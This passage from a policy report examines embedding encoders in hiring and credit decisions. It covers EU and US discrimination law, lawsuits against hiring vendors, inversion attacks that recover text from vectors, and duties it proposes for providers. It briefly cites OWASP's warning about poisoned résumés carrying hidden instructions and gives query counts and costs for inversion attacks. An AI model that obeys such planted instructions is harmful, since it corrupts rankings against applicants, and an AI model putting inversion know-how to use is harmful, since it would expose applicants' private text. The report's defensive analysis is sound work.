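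The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament voted in June to delay them (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The new date for uses such as hiring and credit is 2 December 2027. Until then, anyone harmed by a biased ranking in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and equality law.

### US employment and credit law

US federal law prohibits discrimination in hiring whatever tool an employer uses. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and a separate law protects workers aged 40 and over. An employer can break Title VII without intending to, through what lawyers call disparate impact. If a practice excludes one group more often, the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, applicants can win if the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as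 well and harmed the group less.

The choice of encoder could become part of such a case. In the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, an open encoder would pass on less of the bias than OpenAI's. An applicant's lawyer could present such an encoder as the less discriminatory alternative if it selected good candidates just as reliably.

Title VII may also limit the remedies, because it forbids employers to alter employment test results on the basis of race or sex. A method that subtracts a different amount from each vector according to the applicant's recorded sex might break this rule. LEACE carries less risk because, once fitted, it applies the same formula to everyone. This too is interpretation, since the law predates both methods.

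The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, marital status and several other characteristics. It also requires them to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. This makes embeddings hard to use in practice, because a lender that reduces an applicant's letter to 30 numbers can't explain a refusal by saying that the seventeenth number was too low.

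Federal enforcement against disparate impact has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has moved to remove disparate impact from its credit rules. Job applicants can still sue under Title VII. Some local laws go further, such as New York City's, which has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The audits compare selection rates by sex and race, so they can reveal a disparity but not whether the encoder caused it.

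### Workday and the liability of vendors

Employers make the final hiring decisions, so software vendors have often argued that discrimination law does not apply to them. The main test of this argument is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday and was rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let its tools do part of the work of rejecting and recommending candidates. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim.

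According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a June 2026 ruling requires Workday to also face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The rulings only allow the applicants to try to prove their claims, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated.

An embedding provider is one step further from the decision than Workday. The judge distinguished tools that help to choose candidates from ordinary office software such as spreadsheets, and an encoder neither rejects nor recommends anyone. If Amina's agency built a ranking tool on OpenAI's encoder, the agent theory would more naturally apply to the maker of the ranking tool. A provider that sold an encoder trained on hiring outcomes, with a ready-made score for "fit", would be much closer to Workday's position.

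In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, itself made an automated decision under the GDPR when lenders relied heavily on its score. The ruling probably does not apply to the provider of a general-purpose encoder, because a vector alone does not indicate which applicants a lender should refuse.

Applicants can also sue vendors under laws other than discrimination law. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose matching system embeds résumés, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They argue that its candidate scores are consumer reports, which people have a right to see and dispute. If they win, applicants could see their scores, but they would still learn little from the vectors behind them.

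### What providers and security guidance already cover

Providers' documents are clearest about what happens to customers' text. OpenAI promises not to train on API data by default, limits abuse logs to 30 days, and lets approved customers use its embedding service with no logs of their content. Under the Gemini API terms that Google published in 2025, Google may use text sent through the free tier to improve its products, but not text from paying customers. A small agency testing an encoder on real résumés could easily choose the free tier and expose them to that use.

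OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and insurance without human review. This rule works poorly for ranking systems. If a recruiter reviews the top 20 of 500 applicants, a person has reviewed everyone who is invited, but nobody has looked at the 480 applicants ranked lower.

Documentation about bias tends to be general. Google's description of EmbeddingGemma lists bias as a risk and encourages developers to monitor for it. OpenAI's guide to an earlier generation of encoders was more specific, reporting tests in which the encoders linked European American names with positive sentiment more strongly than they did African American names. IBM Developer's warning about inversion is more direct than anything in the retention terms of OpenAI or Google.

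OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, included "vector and embedding weaknesses" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers inversion, leaks between customers who share a database, and poisoned documents, such as a résumé with hidden instructions. OWASP recommends fine-grained access controls, separation of different users' data, checks on incoming documents and detailed logs of what the system retrieves. These measures protect the database, but they don't protect a vector that has left it or address biased scores.

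German data protection authorities have also begun to look at vector databases. Their joint conference, the DSK, issued guidance on systems that retrieve documents for a language model, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, from Bavaria's authority, the BayLfD, describes splitting and embedding documents as steps in such a system.

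### Publishing leakage and bias tests

Morris and colleagues want organisations to protect vectors as they would text, and Liu and colleagues want audits, but neither team set out in detail what an embedding provider should do. The duties below are therefore this report's own analysis, except where a named author proposed them.

A provider could test an encoder once and give the results to every customer. Customers comparing encoders today can find out how well each one performs in search, but usually not how much of the original text can be recovered from its vectors or how strongly those vectors encode gender. After Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys removed gender terms from biographies, their gender classifier made different errors with different encoders. It correctly identified 80% of the men and 69% of the women with fastText, and 73% of the men and 79% of the women with GloVe. A single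 accuracy figure would hide which group is more exposed. Their classifier also used structured data about each applicant, whereas a provider should report results for the vector alone.

Providers would need to update their results with every version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave language models pairs of identical profiles under different names. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo chose White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. GPT-4o-mini chose Black-sounding names 0.6 points more often, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable preference. These models are text generators, not encoders, but there is no obvious reason to expect encoders to be more stable.

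A company that can train an encoder can easily afford the computing, but finding people who have stated their gender, age or race is harder. In the EU, race is sensitive data, and the AI Act allows its use to detect bias only under strict conditions. Synthetic profiles with swapped names avoid this problem but contain fewer of the clues found in real letters.

Providers should publish what their tests exposed, though they may object that only the deployer knows the context. Liu and colleagues' results support that objection where safety is concerned, since safety did not carry over from one vector to another. Providers should therefore leave any claim of safety to deployers who have tested their own systems. Exposure is more likely to carry over. If an attack recovers most names from 30-token notes in the provider's test, a clinic that stores similar notes has no reason to expect a better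 result.

Published tests could also help attackers, though probably not much, because researchers have already released code for several attacks and a thief usually can't choose which encoder the victim used. A provider can publish scores and settings without releasing a trained attack model. The EDPB encourages experts to develop and share knowledge of re-identification techniques, because data holders can't assess a risk they don't understand.

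A more serious problem is that a provider could choose tests that make its encoder look good. Zhang and Chu's proposal that auditors choose the settings in advance would work for leakage tests too. With that safeguard, publishing test results looks like the most valuable of these duties, because customers still deciding which encoder to buy can't easily do the testing themselves.

### Warning customers about inversion

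A warning takes providers almost no effort, and the law already discourages false reassurance. The EDPB wants data holders to avoid words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. This applies to the agency and not directly to its suppliers, but the agency could mislead its applicants by repeating a supplier's claim that vectors work like hashes.

Providers could usefully give customers a specific warning that anyone with access to the encoder may be able to recover a single sentence word for word, or much of the wording of a paragraph, from its vector, that nobody has shown long documents to be safe, and that customers should guard vectors as they guard text. Customers may ignore a general warning, and a dramatic one would go beyond the evidence, since published tests of vec2text stop at 128 tokens.

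This requirement would also work for downloadable encoders. A company that publishes weights can't control who uses them, but it writes the description people read before downloading them. Requiring this much of every provider seems easy to justify.

### Retention and bulk queries

A hosted provider receives the original text, which reveals more than any vector. Deleting it promptly protects applicants against a breach at the provider, but investigators lose evidence of misuse. Hussain describes Harvey's policy of applying the same retention rules to vectors as to documents, which is a sensible model for caches and database hosts too. A short default retention period would protect small customers, who are the least likely to apply for an exemption from logging.

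Providers could also watch for customers who appear to be running attacks. Vec2text in its strongest form embeds 64 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or 3,200 texts for every stolen vector. An attack on 40,000 short texts would therefore need 128 million queries. A provider could notice that much traffic, but price alone would not deter the attacker, since the queries would cost only about $400 at the 2023 price.

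Volume is a poor signal, however, because a shop that indexes 128 million product descriptions sends as many texts as the attacker. Similarity between texts is a better signal, since the attacker sends thousands of variations on one sentence and the shop's descriptions differ from one another. To detect this, the provider has to compare customers' texts or vectors over time, which conflicts with deleting them immediately. It could keep only a running count of near-duplicates in memory, but an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts.

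No one controls access to downloadable encoders, which is a decisive objection to requiring providers to monitor queries. A thief with an open encoder sends no queries to a provider, and ALGEN needs no queries even against a commercial encoder if some pairs of text and vectors have leaked. Monitoring may be worthwhile for a company that keeps its encoder private and serves few customers, but a general legal duty to monitor would increase surveillance of ordinary customers and stop few thieves.

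### Telling customers about new attacks

Deployers have a legal reason to want this information. The EDPB points out that re-identification gets easier over time and expects AI agents to make it easier still. If the risk stops being insignificant, data that used to be anonymous becomes personal again, and the company that holds it is accountable for how it handles the data. For example, a recruitment agency that relied on noise of 0.01 should have reconsidered in August 2026, when Wang and colleagues published their attack on noisy vectors, but few agencies read such papers.

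Software companies publish security notices when someone finds a flaw, and embedding providers could do the same. They would need to follow the research and decide which attacks are credible for their encoders. A company that offers only downloads has no list of customers to notify, but it can post the notice on the download page.

A notice can prompt a deployer to stop an export, tell applicants about an earlier breach or switch to a form of the vector that reveals less, though it can't bring back stolen vectors. The greater danger is that providers will send so many minor alerts that nobody reads them. They could limit notices to attacks that succeed on their own encoder with less access, or on longer texts, than earlier attacks. With that limit, the duty places little burden on providers and fills a gap that no contract between the agency and its database host can.

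### Making deletion work

If Amina asks the agency to erase her data and the law entitles her to erasure, the agency has to erase her vector too. The agency and its database host do most of this work. They need a record of which vectors came from her documents, including copies in backups, and the letter's vector may be stored in a different system from the letter. A hosted provider's part is to delete any logged text and confirm the deletion.

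Averages, such as the customer profiles in OpenAI's guide, make deletion harder. Suppose a customer wrote three reviews with the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (1.4, 2, 0.8), and the profile is one third of that. The customer deletes the third review, and the shop recomputes the profile as the average of the other two, (0.7, 0.7, 0). Anyone who has both profiles can multiply the old one by three and subtract twice the new one:

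(1.4, 2, 0.8) − (1.4, 1.4, 0) = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The result is the vector of the deleted review. The EDPB gives a similar example with salaries, in which a company pays six engineers €550,000 in total and a team of five of them €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. To delete a review properly, the shop also has to erase old versions of the profile.

Providers never see these databases, so a duty to erase customers' vectors would make no sense for them. They can reasonably owe support, such as prompt deletion of logs and instructions for tracking where each vector came from. Deletion would be much more expensive for an encoder trained on customers' own texts, because removing one person's influence may require retraining it. It is better to decide before such training whether the texts are needed.

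### Access for auditors

Customers and regulators may not trust tests that a provider runs on its own product. An outside auditor can check them, but needs a fixed version of the encoder, enough queries for a realistic attack and permission to try one. Terms of service can hinder such audits. OpenAI's terms, for instance, prohibit reverse engineering its models, and an auditor could reasonably wonder whether training a system to invert embeddings counts. A written exemption for good-faith testing would settle the question with little effort.

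Giving an auditor permission to query a commercial encoder adds little risk of helping attackers, because anyone with a credit card can already query it. If the auditor also wants the weights or the training data, the provider can offer supervised access on its own machines. CNIL already expects developers to show regulators their analysis of whether a model contains personal data, which is a precedent for supervised access.

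To find out whether Amina had lost a job interview unfairly, an auditor would need the agency's scoring model, its past ratings and the applicants' demographic data. A trusted third party could hold the demographic data, as Xin and colleagues suggest. Access to the encoder would be of little use, so for decisions, the agency and its software vendor should have a stronger duty to provide access than the embedding provider. The provider should be required to answer the agency's and vendor's questions about the encoder.
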